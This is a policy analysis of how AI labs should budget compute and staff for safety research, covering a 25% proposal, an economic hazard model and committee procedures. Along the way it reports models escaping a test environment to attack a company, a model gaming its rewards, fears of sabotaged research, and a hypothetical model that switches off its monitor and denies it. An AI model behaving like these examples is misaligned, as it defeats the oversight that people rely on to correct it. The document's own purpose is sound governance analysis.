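*We need commitments for 25% compute for safety by 205 ECI points* (ptd, November 2026) proposes that labs commit to devoting 25% of their compute to safety by the time models score 205 on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmark results into one score. Models would have to become much stronger to reach that score. The safety share would then keep rising as models became more capable.

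The table converts these numbers to shares of a lab's total compute, for a lab that uses half its compute for research, including safety research. It assumes that a share of the research budget buys the same share of research compute.

| Source of the figure | Safety share and stated total | Share of all compute |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's estimate for July 2026 | 6% of research compute | 3% |
| Bengio and colleagues | At least 33% of research budgets | At least 17% |
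| AI Futures Project, at the start | 5% of all compute | 5% |
| AI Futures Project, later | 25% of all compute | 25% |
| ptd, at 205 ECI points | 25% of compute, total not named in the headline demand | 25%, or 12.5% if it means research compute |

A quarter of Anthropic's compute spending in the first half of 2026 would be about $2.2 billion. The rough estimate for its safety research in that period was $356 million.

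### The nuclear comparison

ptd bases the 25 per cent on nuclear power. Safety accounts for 20 to 30 per cent of a plant's capital costs at the lower bound, on ptd's reading of two sources, and 25 is the midpoint. One of the sources summarises answers from reactor vendors, who may differ in what they count as safety. If the range really is a lower bound, its midpoint is also too low as an estimate of what plants spend.

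Even an accurate figure would be a poor guide for an AI lab. Capital costs pay for building a plant, whereas a lab uses compute continuously. Much of a plant's safety spending also goes to equipment whose purpose engineers understand well, such as containment structures and emergency cooling. The closest equivalents at a lab are safeguards and security, so the comparison is little help in deciding how much a lab should spend on research into problems that nobody yet knows how to solve.

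The nuclear percentage is also a result of safety requirements rather than a target. Regulators decide what a plant must withstand, engineers design it to meet those requirements, and the design determines the cost. A lab that copied the percentage without the requirements could use a quarter of its compute for safety and still not run an essential test.

The 205-point trigger is based on a comparison of two disasters. ptd puts the damage from Chernobyl at $700 billion and the damage from the 2026 Binance hack, arguably the worst AI attack so far, at $3–6 billion. The strongest public model at the time of the hack was OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, which scores 169. The length of task that a model could complete used to double with each 5-point rise in score, and ptd assumes that the danger doubles too. Damage of $3–6 billion would have to double about seven or eight times to reach $700 billion, which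 corresponds to a rise of 34 to 39 points, to a score between 203 and 208.

ptd calls the doubling assumption heavily simplified and inaccurate. A tenfold error in either damage estimate would move the trigger by about 17 points. The damage a model causes also depends on who uses it and which safeguards are in place, which the index does not measure. And 205 is only 5 points below the level at which, on the AI Futures Project's estimate, AI would outperform top experts at nearly all cognitive work. ptd admits that asking for only 25 per cent so late looks like "a bad joke" beside the other plans, and defends it as something labs might accept and later build on.

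### Gan's model of a lab

Gan models one lab from the point at which AI fully automates coding to the point at which it outperforms top human experts. Capability, *F*, rises from 0 to 1 over this period. The lab gives a share *x* of its compute to capability research, *s* to safety research and *i* to customers:

*x* + *s* + *i* = 1

Gan assumed baseline shares of 50, 5 and 45 per cent, using published figures from Anthropic as a rough guide. Total compute, *K*, doubles every six months. Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure grew that fast, from $1.39 billion in the second quarter of 2025 to $5.56 billion in the same quarter of 2026, though Gan treats this as a fast case.

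The speed of capability research depends on its compute and on how good the current model is:

d*F*/d*t* = φ(*F*) × (*xK*)^ε

The term φ(*F*) rises tenfold over the period because better models speed up research. Gan sets ε at one half, so halving the research share slows research to 71 per cent of its previous pace rather than to 50 per cent. The lab finishes in 18 months at the baseline shares. Halving the research share extends this to only 22.1 months, because growth in total compute makes up for part of the cut.

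Safety research adds to a stock of knowledge, *S*, at a rate proportional to

*y*(*s*) = ½ + ½ × √(*s*/0.05)

Half of the learning at the baseline share therefore needs no dedicated compute, and might come from studying models the lab has already released. The other half has diminishing returns to compute, so doubling the safety share from 5 to 10 per cent raises total learning by only about a fifth.

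The danger in the model is a permanent loss of human control over AI. Its hazard, meaning the probability per month that this happens if it has not happened yet, is

λ = [*h*(*F*) + *k*(*F*) × d*F*/d*t*] × e^(−*S*)

Gan calls *h* state risk. It builds up each month a lab spends at a given level of capability, because a model in use keeps getting chances to act against its developers' intentions. The other kind, *k*, is step risk and comes from training a stronger model. A lab that takes two months instead of one to pass through a level incurs twice the state risk there but the same step risk. Safety knowledge reduces both risks in the same proportion, and each increase of about 0.69 in *S* halves them from then on.

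*H* is the total hazard over the whole period, and the probability of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−*H*). A regulator chooses the shares to minimise this probability within two limits. In the main case, customers can lose at most 11.5 per cent of the value of the services they would otherwise have received during the 18 months, and no level of capability can arrive more than 12 months late.

### Customers or capability research?

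Taking the compute from customers doesn't delay new models, but customers get less service in the meantime. If it comes from capability research instead, customers keep their current share but better models arrive later. The delay gives safety knowledge more time to build up before each dangerous level of capability, though it also adds state risk, the risk that accumulates the longer the world stays in a vulnerable state.

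Delay also postpones the end of the period, when the lab no longer needs compute for capability research and can offer it to customers. The lab loses a lot by waiting if customers can use all the freed chips, but little if the chips are unsuited to serving them.

Gan compares the sources by how much hazard each removes per unit of service that customers lose. Let *R* be the reduction in hazard and *c* the loss of services from moving a little compute into safety. Capability research is the cheaper source when

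*R*(research) / *c*(research) > *R*(customers) / *c*(customers)

The table shows this test applied after safety's share has risen to 14.8 per cent, with the increase taken from customers, who keep 35.2 per cent. Services are measured in units of Gan's index, and both columns give values per unit of share moved.

| Source of the next addition to safety | Hazard removed | Services lost | Hazard removed per unit lost |
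|---|---|---|---|
| Customers | 3.29 | 39.3 | 0.084 |
| Capability research, if customers can use all the freed compute | 4.10 | 66.1 | 0.062 |
| Capability research, if they can use none of it | 4.10 | 37.1 | 0.111 |

Taking compute from capability research removes 25 per cent more hazard than taking it from customers, so it is worthwhile as long as the loss in services is less than 25 per cent greater, or about 49 units. Whether the loss stays below that limit depends on the share of compute that customers will have after the lab finishes. Capability research is the better source if that share is below 63.5 per cent, and customers are if it is higher.

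Customers would end up with 95 per cent of compute if they could use all the compute taken from research, and 45 per cent if they could use none of it. A real lab's figure therefore depends partly on its hardware. Anthropic has a single pool of compute, so its figure would probably be near the top of this range, though some of its infrastructure may be unsuitable for customers.

### Results and their limits

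In the baseline, the probability of catastrophe is 75 per cent. Taking a constant safety share of 14.8 per cent from customers' share of compute lowers it to 57.7 per cent. If customers cannot use the freed compute, the best constant shares are 40.7 per cent for capability research, 14.3 per cent for safety and 45 per cent for customers. These shares lower the probability to 54.8 per cent and delay the finish by 1.2 months.

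At this level of sacrifice, the timing of safety compute matters more than where it is taken from. The best plan Gan found for taking compute from customers starts with more than a third of all compute in safety and returns to 5 per cent halfway through the rise in capability. It lowers the probability to 51 per cent. Starting early helps because knowledge gained then reduces all later hazard, and because customers lose less when models are weaker and compute is scarcer.

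As the safety share grows, more of it should come from capability research, because each further cut to customers' share hurts them more. Once customers have given up about 30 per cent of their services, taking the next addition from research does less harm, even if customers could use all the freed compute later.

These probabilities are illustrations, not forecasts. The 75 per cent comes from a worked example that the AI Futures Project used to explain a proposal, while saying that it was highly uncertain about both the speed of progress and the difficulty of the problem. In the same example, it assumed that well-run regulation could reduce the risk to 40 per cent. Gan assumed that a 12-month pause at the start would have that effect, then calculated how productive safety research would have to be to produce it. A reader who thinks safety research achieves little has no reason to accept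 the fall from 75 to 51 per cent.

The choice of where to take the compute from is less sensitive to the overall danger. With a starting probability of 25 per cent, the same kind of plan lowers it to 14 per cent, and the threshold stays at 63.5 per cent. The productivity of safety research matters more. At a tenth of the baseline productivity, the threshold drops to 38.2 per cent, and customers are the better source even if they can use none of the freed compute. Extra time is then worth little, because the lab learns too slowly to make up for the longer exposure.

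The answer also depends on how customers value the service they lose. Gan assumes that its value rises with the square root of quality-adjusted compute. If value rises in proportion to compute, the threshold is 36.5 per cent. If it rises with the fourth root, the threshold exceeds 100 per cent and the compute for safety should come from capability research in every case.

Extra safety compute should come from slowing capability work if research takes more than 64 per cent of a lab's compute at the start, because taking a point from a large share causes little delay. Gan uses the minimum research share of 73 per cent from Anthropic's accounts and concludes that Anthropic should do this. But subtracting Tom's Hardware's allowance for free users and roughly 4 points for safety research leaves about 62 per cent, which still includes employees' everyday use of Claude. These figures are minimums,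 so the true share could be above or below 64 per cent, which makes Gan's conclusion less secure.

Gan discloses that Anthropic's Claude helped with the paper's algebra, code and editing, and says he checked all the output. The formulas are published and anyone can run the model on a companion web page, so other economists can test it. Errors in the algebra are probably a smaller worry than the inputs, which would be just as uncertain if Gan had done all the work himself.

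### Fixed shares, marginal value or required tasks

A fixed share lets a safety team plan around what it will get. Outsiders can also check whether the lab kept its promise, but only if the lab defines the total, which OpenAI did not do in 2023. One objection to a fixed share is that nobody knows in advance how much compute safety research can use well.

In Gan's model, this ignorance makes surprisingly little difference unless safety work also advances capability. He tested constant shares under 13 assumptions about how safety research works, including weaker results and knowledge that becomes less useful for stronger models. In the ten cases where safety work did not advance capability, the best share chosen in advance came within 0.3 percentage points of the best constant share chosen with full knowledge. Where it did, the gap reached almost 6 points even at the smallest budget. A lab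 that wants to set a constant share therefore needs to know how much its safety projects also speed up capability research.

A constant safety share loses more because it ignores timing. Gan's front-loaded plan beats the constant one by 6.7 points. The AI Futures Project would instead concentrate the effort later. It argues that fixed limits on research compute cause most of their delay while capabilities are still fairly low, whereas a slowdown is worth more later, when the danger is greater and AI systems can help with safety research.

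This disagreement depends largely on how much more productive safety research becomes as models improve. Gan's baseline assumes that its productivity stays constant. Under his assumptions, the best plan could raise safety's compute relative to customers' only if safety research became more than 3.2 times as productive over the period. That may well happen if AI systems become good safety researchers. But a lab that waits for them will have less safety knowledge to protect it in the meantime, and will have to trust the systems it is trying to make safe.

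Funding by marginal value, the rule behind Stein's winner-picking, is the best of these methods if managers can measure what the last chip adds in each use, but they cannot measure this for safety. Gan says that testing his model would require measuring how quickly particular safety work reduces the assessed hazard, rather than how many papers or tests it produces. A committee can still use marginal value to compare proposals within safety, because experts can often rank two experiments even if they cannot compare the value of either with that of a new product.

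Funding by required tasks means listing what the lab must do before it trains or releases a model, then adding up the chips and people needed. Suppose a lab with 100,000 H100-equivalents releases four models a year, and testing each one takes 2,000 chips for six weeks. Testing then uses an average of about 920 chips over the year, or less than 1 per cent of the total. But the lab needs 2 per cent while a test is running, and 4 per cent if two tests overlap. A lab that budgets only for the average will be short of chips just before a launch.

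The AI Futures Project's preferred regulation would have a similar effect. Independent assessors would estimate the risk that each lab creates over a coming period, and the government might require labs to keep that risk below, say, 1 per cent a month. A lab would then spend what it needed to meet the limit. It might choose a safer but less efficient design, or withdraw a model that had misbehaved, and neither would count towards its safety share.

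The AI Futures Project acknowledges that assessments of near-term risk give labs little reason to fund research that may pay off only years later. Labs would also press the assessors to accept low estimates. Task-based funding therefore suits evaluations and safeguards better than open-ended research, whose tasks nobody can list in advance. For that research, a fixed share is reasonable because there is no good measure, even if the exact figure is somewhat arbitrary.

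### Could safety teams use more compute?

Some safety work can use large amounts of compute. According to the AI Futures Project, some research programmes need it for experiments, and some safety methods need it while a model runs, for instance to monitor the model more thoroughly. OpenAI's Superalignment team repeatedly asked for more compute than it got, but this was one team with a very small share, so its requests are weak evidence about whether safety researchers could use a quarter of a lab's chips.

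Even a constant share soon amounts to a lot of compute. If a lab's total doubles every six months, as in Gan's model, a safety team with 5 per cent has four times as many chips after a year. If its share also rises to 25 per cent, it has 20 times as many. To use them well, the lab would have to hire 20 times as many safety researchers, give each researcher 20 times as much useful work to run, or do some of both. Gan's model leaves out staff, so its results depend on the assumption that the team can make good use of the extra chips.

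Because returns diminish, raising the safety share fivefold, from 5 to 25 per cent, increases the rate of learning by only 62 per cent under Gan's formula. If even less of the learning depends on compute, slowing capability research becomes the better option. The threshold rises from 63.5 to 75.2 per cent when three quarters of baseline learning needs no dedicated compute, and to above 100 per cent when nine tenths needs none. If safety researchers are short of time rather than chips, a lab can therefore help them more by slowing down its next model than by giving them more chips.

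AI agents could change this by doing work that now takes researchers' time. Anthropic's July figures suggest the change has begun. Safety accounted for 12 per cent of the compute used in AI-driven research, on the most plausible reading, and 6 per cent of research compute overall. AI-driven work therefore made up about twice as large a share of the compute for safety research as of the compute for capability research. The figures do not measure the quality of the results or the human time saved.

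Human checking limits how far compute can replace staff. Suppose a researcher spends 20 hours on each experiment, four of them checking the result. If agents take over everything except the checking, the researcher can oversee five times as many experiments. Faster agents won't raise that number further unless people spend less time checking or let another model do it. A lab might let a model check a routine test, but that is harder to accept when the experiment tests whether models deceive their overseers.

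The AI Futures Project also worries that future models could sabotage research and make their successors loyal to them rather than to people. One of its proposals would let labs do AI research only with models that finished training at least nine months earlier, ideally with exceptions for safety research, testing and monitoring. Without those exceptions, safety teams would have to use older agents and would need more people to do the same amount of work. But the exceptions would give labs a new reason to label their research as safety work.

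### The case against a larger share

Slowing capability research postpones its benefits. In *Should we "pace" AI self-improvement?*, Fist and Khan of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, mention new cures and abundant robotic labour. They say nobody should take a slowdown lightly, but they support preparing for one. If the compute comes from customers instead, people who already use AI get less of it. In Gan's model, moving 5 percentage points of compute from customers to safety reduces the value of their service by nearly 6 per cent until the lab finishes.

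*23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, by Fist, Khan and colleagues, proposes that labs move resources only after automated AI research passes a threshold of severe risk. The government would then encourage labs to shift from the riskiest research to work that makes automation safer or brings existing AI to more people. The paper also recommends that any policy avoid slowing the spread of existing AI, which counts against taking compute from customers. Waiting for the threshold limits the losses if the danger turns out to be small, but a safety team needs time to hire and plan, so some of the spending has to come earlier.

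A lab that acts alone may also fall behind less careful rivals. *Compute pricing and the AI safety tax* summarises a model by Robert Trager, Nicholas Emery-Xu and a co-author in which competing developers divide their spending between safety and performance. Spending more on safety lowers the chance of a disaster but makes a developer less competitive, a loss called the "safety tax". Rodriguez (2026), in *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own*, argues that a lab that holds back loses customers, investors and its best researchers. Anthropic used similar reasoning when it dropped its pledge to pause development, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. If the most cautious lab falls behind, its larger safety share is spent on a less advanced model, while labs that spend less on safety build the leading ones.

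How serious this is depends on how far a lab falls behind. By Gan's research equation, moving 5 percentage points of compute from capability research to safety would delay an 18-month programme by about 18 days. Under the AI Futures Project's minimums, the same programme would take about ten months longer than under Gan's baseline, because capability research would have the equivalent of 10 per cent of compute instead of 50 per cent. The 10 per cent counts published safety research, which the project assumes would advance capability as much as another 5 per cent of compute would.

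ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* puts Chinese labs six to seven months behind American ones, and estimates that the gap would be 13 to 14 months if they could not learn from American models and methods. Because Chinese labs rely on this learning, a slowdown in the United States would slow them too. Each advance also takes several times as much compute as the last, so a lab that gives up a large share of its compute loses less ground than the size of the cut suggests. The article concludes that limits on compute would shrink the American lead but probably not eliminate it. This eases the worry about falling behind China more than the worry about falling behind other American labs, which may be only weeks apart.

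A minimum safety share that applied to every American lab would remove much of the disadvantage a lab faces against its domestic rivals when it puts resources into safety, but each lab would need to know that the others were complying. Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, argues that nearly any limit on the resources for AI research depends on audited reports of how labs use their compute. Without such reports, a lab could move the forbidden work to chips that nobody monitors.

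## How could a budget committee set, review and move compute and staff?

A lab that has decided what share of its resources goes to safety still has to assign chips and staff positions each quarter, and to change the division if something goes wrong between quarters. The procedure proposed below combines practices that labs and other large companies already use, such as a fixed budget calendar, a reserve, advance rules for emergencies and temporary staff transfers. No lab has described running all of it, and the numbers are illustrative.

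### Members and bids

The committee needs the heads of capability research, product and safety, who compete for chips, and the people who run infrastructure, finance, recruitment and security. An executive who runs none of the competing units, such as the chief operating officer, would chair it. A committee of research managers alone would be too narrow. Anthropic writes in its Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of its safety goals, that many of these goals need large company-wide efforts, with departments coordinating across reporting lines.

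The head of safety should have their own seat on the budget committee. In July 2026 OpenAI merged safety and research under Mia Glaese, who reports to the chief research officer, Mark Chen, according to aidatumpoint's *The Safety Function Gets a New Boss Who Does Not Report to Safety*. If a lab organised like this gave seats only to its top executives, one member would speak for both capability and safety research. That member could settle any conflict between the two before the meeting, and the others would see only a combined total for research.

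A safety head's seat on the budget committee matters most when a launch date is close. Two OpenAI employees warned executives that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during testing, according to a New York Times investigation based on emails and unnamed employees, carried by DT Next as *OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn't Doing Enough About Security*. The executives answered that the tests had to go ahead as fast as possible so that the models could come out on time. Months later, in July 2026, OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment and attacked the AI company Hugging Face. A safety head on a budget committee might have received the same answer, but the committee would have had to discuss how much compute and staff the monitoring needed and why the lab could not spare them.

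Two weeks before each quarter, every unit fills in the same short form. The unit compares the compute it received last quarter with what the committee promised, and lists its staff, its vacancies and how much compute each person can keep in use. It describes what it would do with its present allotment, with 25% less and with 50% more. It also separates work with a fixed date, such as an evaluation before a launch, from work that can stop at a day's notice.

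Listing staff beside compute shows which of the two a team is short of. For example, a hypothetical lab might give its 60 safety research staff 4 of its 100 units of compute a week. If each person could use 0.1 unit, together they could use 6, so a third of their capacity is wasted for lack of compute. The committee can see this shortage on the form without waiting for an emergency.

Requests for training runs should include the compute needed to monitor them. In August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) put this at roughly 20 per cent of the inference compute being monitored, with large differences between workloads. If 20 of the invented lab's units were inference that needed monitoring, the monitors would use about 4 more, as much as all of safety research. Charging this to the safety team would either use up the team's allotment or double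 the reported safety share without any new research, so it makes more sense to charge it to the training run.

Outside assessors need compute too. According to thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations in November, including Apollo Research. Apollo will have six people working inside OpenAI for four months, and OpenAI has promised it the tools and compute for independent tests. If a lab makes such a promise without budgeting for it, it may well take the compute from its own safety researchers.

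### The quarterly division

The committee first sets aside the floor, any evaluations with fixed dates that the floor does not cover, and the reserve. It then compares the remaining bids. One quarter's division in the invented lab might look like this:

| Use | Units a week |
|---|---|
| Serving customers | 42 |
| Capability research, including monitoring of its runs | 40 |
| Safety research | 4 |
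| Safeguards for customers' use | 4 |
| Employees' everyday use of models | 3 |
| Reserve | 4 |
| Repairs and spare capacity | 3 |

The floor for safety research is 4 per cent of all compute, and the committee cannot lower it by its own vote. Because the floor is a percentage, the amount of compute it reserves grows when new chips arrive. The floor should also specify the type of chip.

The reserve runs batch jobs that can stop within a day, so its chips are rarely idle. Chips that arrive or become free between meetings go into the reserve until the committee allocates them. Without this rule, the most influential managers would probably get them, as happened with the windfalls that Glaser and colleagues studied.

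Setting budgets quarterly is a compromise between annual budgets, which are too slow for a lab that releases several models a year, and weekly changes, which would keep researchers from planning a month-long experiment. OpenAI's Superalignment team had a quarterly budget and still fared badly, so a quarterly schedule offers little protection without the minimum allotment and the usage reports.

### Usage and results

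Each Monday the scheduling software produces a one-page report showing how much compute each unit was allotted and received, how long its jobs waited, and how many times they were interrupted. If safety research gets less than 90 per cent of its allotment for two weeks in a row, the head of infrastructure must make up the shortfall within the next two weeks. A unit that uses less than its allotment lends out the rest but keeps its claim to it until the quarterly review, because losing unused chips at once would give the unit a reason to run pointless jobs.

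A team can use all its chips without learning anything, so at the quarterly review each safety team reports which questions it tried to answer, what it found and what the lab changed as a result. Evidence that a method fails counts as a finding. Researchers from other teams should check these reports before the committee sees them, because most committee members will not be able to judge the experiments themselves.

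When Anthropic temporarily moved staff to security and related work in spring 2026, it judged teams by results, requiring each to meet strict exit criteria before returning to its previous work. Most had done so by early summer, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). In July the company disclosed that its models had gained access to real computer systems from a misconfigured test environment run by an outside evaluator. Anthropic admits that the spring work had overlooked evaluations, above all those run by third parties. Exit criteria cover only risks that somebody thought of, so a committee should also check for risks that no team was responsible for.

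### Triggers between reviews

Labs already have written rules for stopping work. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* found that the policies of three developers set the timing of evaluations and the conditions for halting development or deployment. At Google DeepMind, internal councils review and approve the response plan when a model reaches an alert threshold, according to the policy quoted in *All the lab's AI safety plans 2025 edition* (2025). A budget trigger would also specify how much compute moves, where it comes from, how long the transfer lasts and what must happen before it ends.

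The trigger should not require certainty. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that on 7 August OpenAI said it could not rule out that its Astra model had critical cyber capabilities, and paused internal work that did not meet stricter security requirements. OpenAI concluded that Astra did meet the threshold in *Path to Astra* (2026), published on 1 September, so a rule requiring confirmation would have taken effect 25 days later.

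The people who dismiss alarms also need supervision. Anthropic found that human reviewers had dismissed some warnings from its automated monitors as false positives, so flawed training tasks stayed in use longer than they should have. At OpenAI, the safety, security and research teams receive the highest-priority alerts and are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

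The committee can allow the on-call staff to pause a run on suspicion, because losing a few hours to a false alarm is tolerable. Moving compute for several weeks over a false alarm is not, so the committee can require the staff to repeat the test before any chips are reassigned.

### Safety cases as a condition for compute

The committee can also refuse to fund a training run until its owners have made a safety case. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines safety cases as "structured, defensible arguments that a system is acceptably safe to deploy" in a given context. The aviation and nuclear power industries use them, and *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) applied the idea to decisions about developing AI systems, including training.

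On 28 September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed that labs should have to prepare structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and receives rewards for good results. 卜's *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a Chinese news account of the guidelines, describes the steps. The training team documents its alignment methods, containment of the model and monitoring. Someone from another team writes a dissent report that looks for flaws in the argument and independently assesses the risk, and the training team must respond. Senior research and safety leaders then review the case, and each can veto the run. According to 凤凰网's *OpenAI提出前沿AI训练安全指导原则* (2026), the executives in charge of the run also answer for the safety case in their performance reviews.

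A budget committee could use these documents to release compute in stages. A run that needs 10 units for eight weeks might first get 1 unit for two weeks, to test a smaller version. The run's owners would add the results to the safety case and then ask for the rest. The trial uses 2 unit-weeks of compute, compared with 80 for the full run, so its main drawback is the delay. OpenAI took a similar approach in August, when it kept its largest planned run on hold while it tested its safeguards on smaller ones.

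The committee should also decide beforehand how to use the chips if the reviewers reject the safety case. Otherwise a rejection would leave a large block of computing power idle, which would give everyone involved a reason to accept a weak case. The bid for the run should include the staff time for writing and challenging the case, or that time will come out of safety research.

OpenAI calls full safety cases "an aspirational north star" and acknowledges that making them as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power will be hard. The guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, not a model's internal use or release, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) described safety cases as a process already in place and required a safety review before a model advances to each new stage. In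 *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, the commentator thezvi thinks full implementation would greatly improve on current practice but is unsure it would be enough.

### Why posts need a slower cycle

A scheduler can reassign chips within minutes and return them the same week. People take longer to become useful in a new job, and a researcher whose project loses its funding after one quarter may leave. The committee should therefore review staff posts every six months, with a forecast for the next eighteen months, and change them between reviews only in an emergency.

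Suppose the invented lab wants 40 more safety researchers and can hire five a month. If one team member leaves each month, the team grows by four a month and reaches its target in ten months. If two leave each month, it takes more than thirteen months. New staff may need another three months to learn the lab's tools and run experiments at full capacity, so hiring does little to help with a test that failed last week.

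One extra departure a month delays the target by a third, so keeping staff matters almost as much as recruiting them. Whether people stay depends on more than compute and pay. The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* reports that David Robinson, who wrote the safety reports for 12 OpenAI launches, resigned and complained that rushing from one launch to the next left too little room for care. In October OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, saying they had violated its policies on sensitive information. The researchers warned that the dismissals could discourage staff from speaking openly about risks. OpenAI denies that their safety concerns played any part, according to Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after 'significant breach of trust'*. A budget committee cannot settle such a dispute, but it can approve safety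 posts for two years at a time and let managers fill vacancies in those posts without asking for approval again.

Secondment, a temporary move to another team, can cover the work until new people arrive. It works best when the two jobs need similar skills. A product engineer can start securing servers fairly soon but may not know how to design an experiment on deception in models. The committee should set an end date, guarantee that seconded staff can return to their old jobs and agree who will assess their work. It should also adjust the lending team's targets, or that team's manager will send the people who are easiest to spare.

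### A central safety unit or embedded staff?

A central safety unit has its own head, budget and headcount, so the committee can see how many people the unit has and send them to an urgent problem. But the unit may hear about a design choice only after engineers have built on it. Safety staff who sit with product and research teams see problems earlier, which is a point in favour of the OpenAI changes that TNW described. However, their manager usually has a release date to meet and can fill their week with other work without changing the budget.

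Embedding also makes it harder to respond to an emergency. If 20 of the invented lab's 60 safety researchers are embedded and their managers will not release them, the other 40 can use only 4 units on the urgent problem, instead of the 6 that all 60 could use.

Anthropic combined the two arrangements when it overhauled its reinforcement learning environments in April. An environment is a set of tasks and rewards that a model practises on. The owners of each environment tested and repaired it, while the company's quality and monitoring teams rebuilt the shared system. Anthropic flagged more than 10 per cent of the environments in its main training mix and removed them until they were fixed. Every repaired environment had to pass a new review before it could enter another training run, so its owners' approval alone was not enough.

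A lab could divide its safety staff in a similar way. Evaluators whose results can stop a launch would stay in the central unit, and safeguards engineers would work within the product teams whose code they need to understand. The head of safety would control all the safety posts and write the performance reviews, including for people who spend a year in another team. The committee would then have one list of safety posts, whichever teams people work in.

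### A failed test, from trigger to review

In the fifth week of the quarter, a model in training at the invented lab fails a safety test. In a simulated company network, it switches off the program that monitors it and then denies doing so. Under the lab's rules, such a failure pauses the run and gives safety research 6 more units for eight weeks.

The on-call staff pause the run within the hour and repeat the test overnight, and the model fails again. The next morning, the head of infrastructure stops the batch jobs in the reserve and gives the reserve's 4 units to safety research. The other 2 units come from the paused run, which had been using 8 of capability research's 40 units.

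The rule has already settled the transfer, so when the committee meets on the third day, it only has to decide what to do with the other 6 units from the paused run. If they went to another capability project, the lab would have delayed one model and sped up another. The committee lends them to customer service for two weeks and will then review the loan.

The committee also has to find people. Safety research now has 10 units of compute, but its 60 researchers can use only 6. The other 4 would sit idle unless the lab added 40 people or an equivalent amount of automated research. Hiring is too slow, so the committee moves 25 people to safety research for three months from the team whose run has stopped, which has time to spare. It also asks the safety team to prepare AI agents that can run the more routine experiments.

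| Weeks after the failure | Who is doing the research | Units in use | Units left over |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | 60 safety researchers | 6 | 4 |
| 3–4 | The same 60, and 25 secondees at half capacity | 7.25 | 2.75 |
| 5–6 | The same 60, and 25 secondees at full capacity | 8.5 | 1.5 |
| 7–8 | The same 85, and agents doing the work of 15 more | 10 | 0 |

Over the eight weeks, the team uses 63.5 of its 80 unit-weeks. The other 16.5 equal about four weeks of its ordinary allotment, so the scheduler lends them to batch jobs until the team can use them. The committee could have moved fewer chips at the start and added more later, but safety researchers would then have had to argue for each addition just as their new colleagues arrived.

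Without the secondees, agents would have to help each researcher use 0.167 unit of compute instead of 0.1. They could do this by taking over most of the work, but if each experiment used as much compute as before, the same 60 people would have two thirds more results to check. Rushing those checks would be especially unwise because the experiments concern a model that lied about its own actions.

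At the eight-week review, the researchers report that they have traced the behaviour to a group of training tasks that rewarded the model for finishing without recorded errors. The lab has repaired the tasks and retrained the model from an earlier version. The retrained model passes the original test and a new one based on the failure. A researcher from another team looked for a different explanation and found none. The usage reports show that safety research received its chips on all but two days.

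The committee lets the run's owners submit a new safety case and ends the emergency transfer. Safety research keeps 2 of the extra units, which gives it 6 instead of its earlier 4, because its bid had shown that 60 people could use 6. The other 4 extra units refill the reserve, and capability research is left with 38 units instead of 40. If the cause had still been unknown, the committee would have extended the transfer and opened permanent posts to replace the secondees, who were due to go back a month later.

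### What the labs did in 2026

Anthropic and OpenAI both interrupted training during 2026, and Anthropic also moved staff. Their own posts give these details:

| Company and period | Reason | Response | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, February | A model was learning to game its rewards | Discarded three days of training and resumed from an earlier version | Three days of training lost |
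| Anthropic, April | Environments had more faults than staff could fix | Froze changes to the environments used in its main training | About a month |
| Anthropic, from early April | Exposure to attack was growing faster than defences | Moved about 150 product engineers and some researchers | Until early summer for most teams |
| Anthropic, after the July incidents | Models had entered real computer systems during tests | Paused cyber evaluations and higher-risk training environments | Several weeks for training, with some environments still paused on 31 August |
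| OpenAI, July and August | The Hugging Face attack, then evidence of Astra's cyber capabilities | Paused reinforcement learning on its latest models | Two weeks, but until 28 August for a large frontier run |

The labs stopped work much faster than they restarted it. Immediately after the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI paused model use in its research clusters for runs that could execute code or reach the internet. It fairly quickly restored a limited, more secure way to run code, then examined each workload separately. A significant number of Astra workloads were still waiting on 18 August.

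OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how the company paused internal access to a model designed to work on long tasks after new kinds of failure. OpenAI turned those failures into evaluations, added monitoring and then restored limited access. A budget rule could require the same steps before a paused project gets its chips back.

Moving people took longer. Anthropic began transferring 150 engineers nearly four months before it disclosed the incidents on 30 July, so the transfer was not a response to them. The security team led the effort, which took priority over other work, including research where necessary. Product teams stopped developing most new features. The engineers went to security, reliability and privacy, which are separate from safety research. Some researchers also moved from training models to safeguards and security, but Anthropic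 does not say how many. The transfer shows that a lab can redirect a large group within months, though it may have added few people to safety research.

The companies also don't disclose in their posts whether the chips freed by pausing training went to safety research, customers or other training runs. OpenAI moved its safety and alignment workloads to the new secure systems first, but that did not necessarily give them more chips. Cancelling a release doesn't necessarily free compute either. After OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1 Astra because of poor results in alignment tests, it hoped to use the same underlying model for further training, according to the Wall Street Journal report that thezvi quotes.

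In August, OpenAI held back its largest run, while Anthropic said that pausing its most capable models would be unnecessary if it followed the safeguards in a 186-page report, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). Both could have been right, because their models and incidents differed. OpenAI later complained that its pause had put it at a competitive disadvantage and that it could not know whether other labs applied comparable standards, as InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports. If labs published their triggers for pausing, outsiders could at least compare what each lab had said it would do with what it did.

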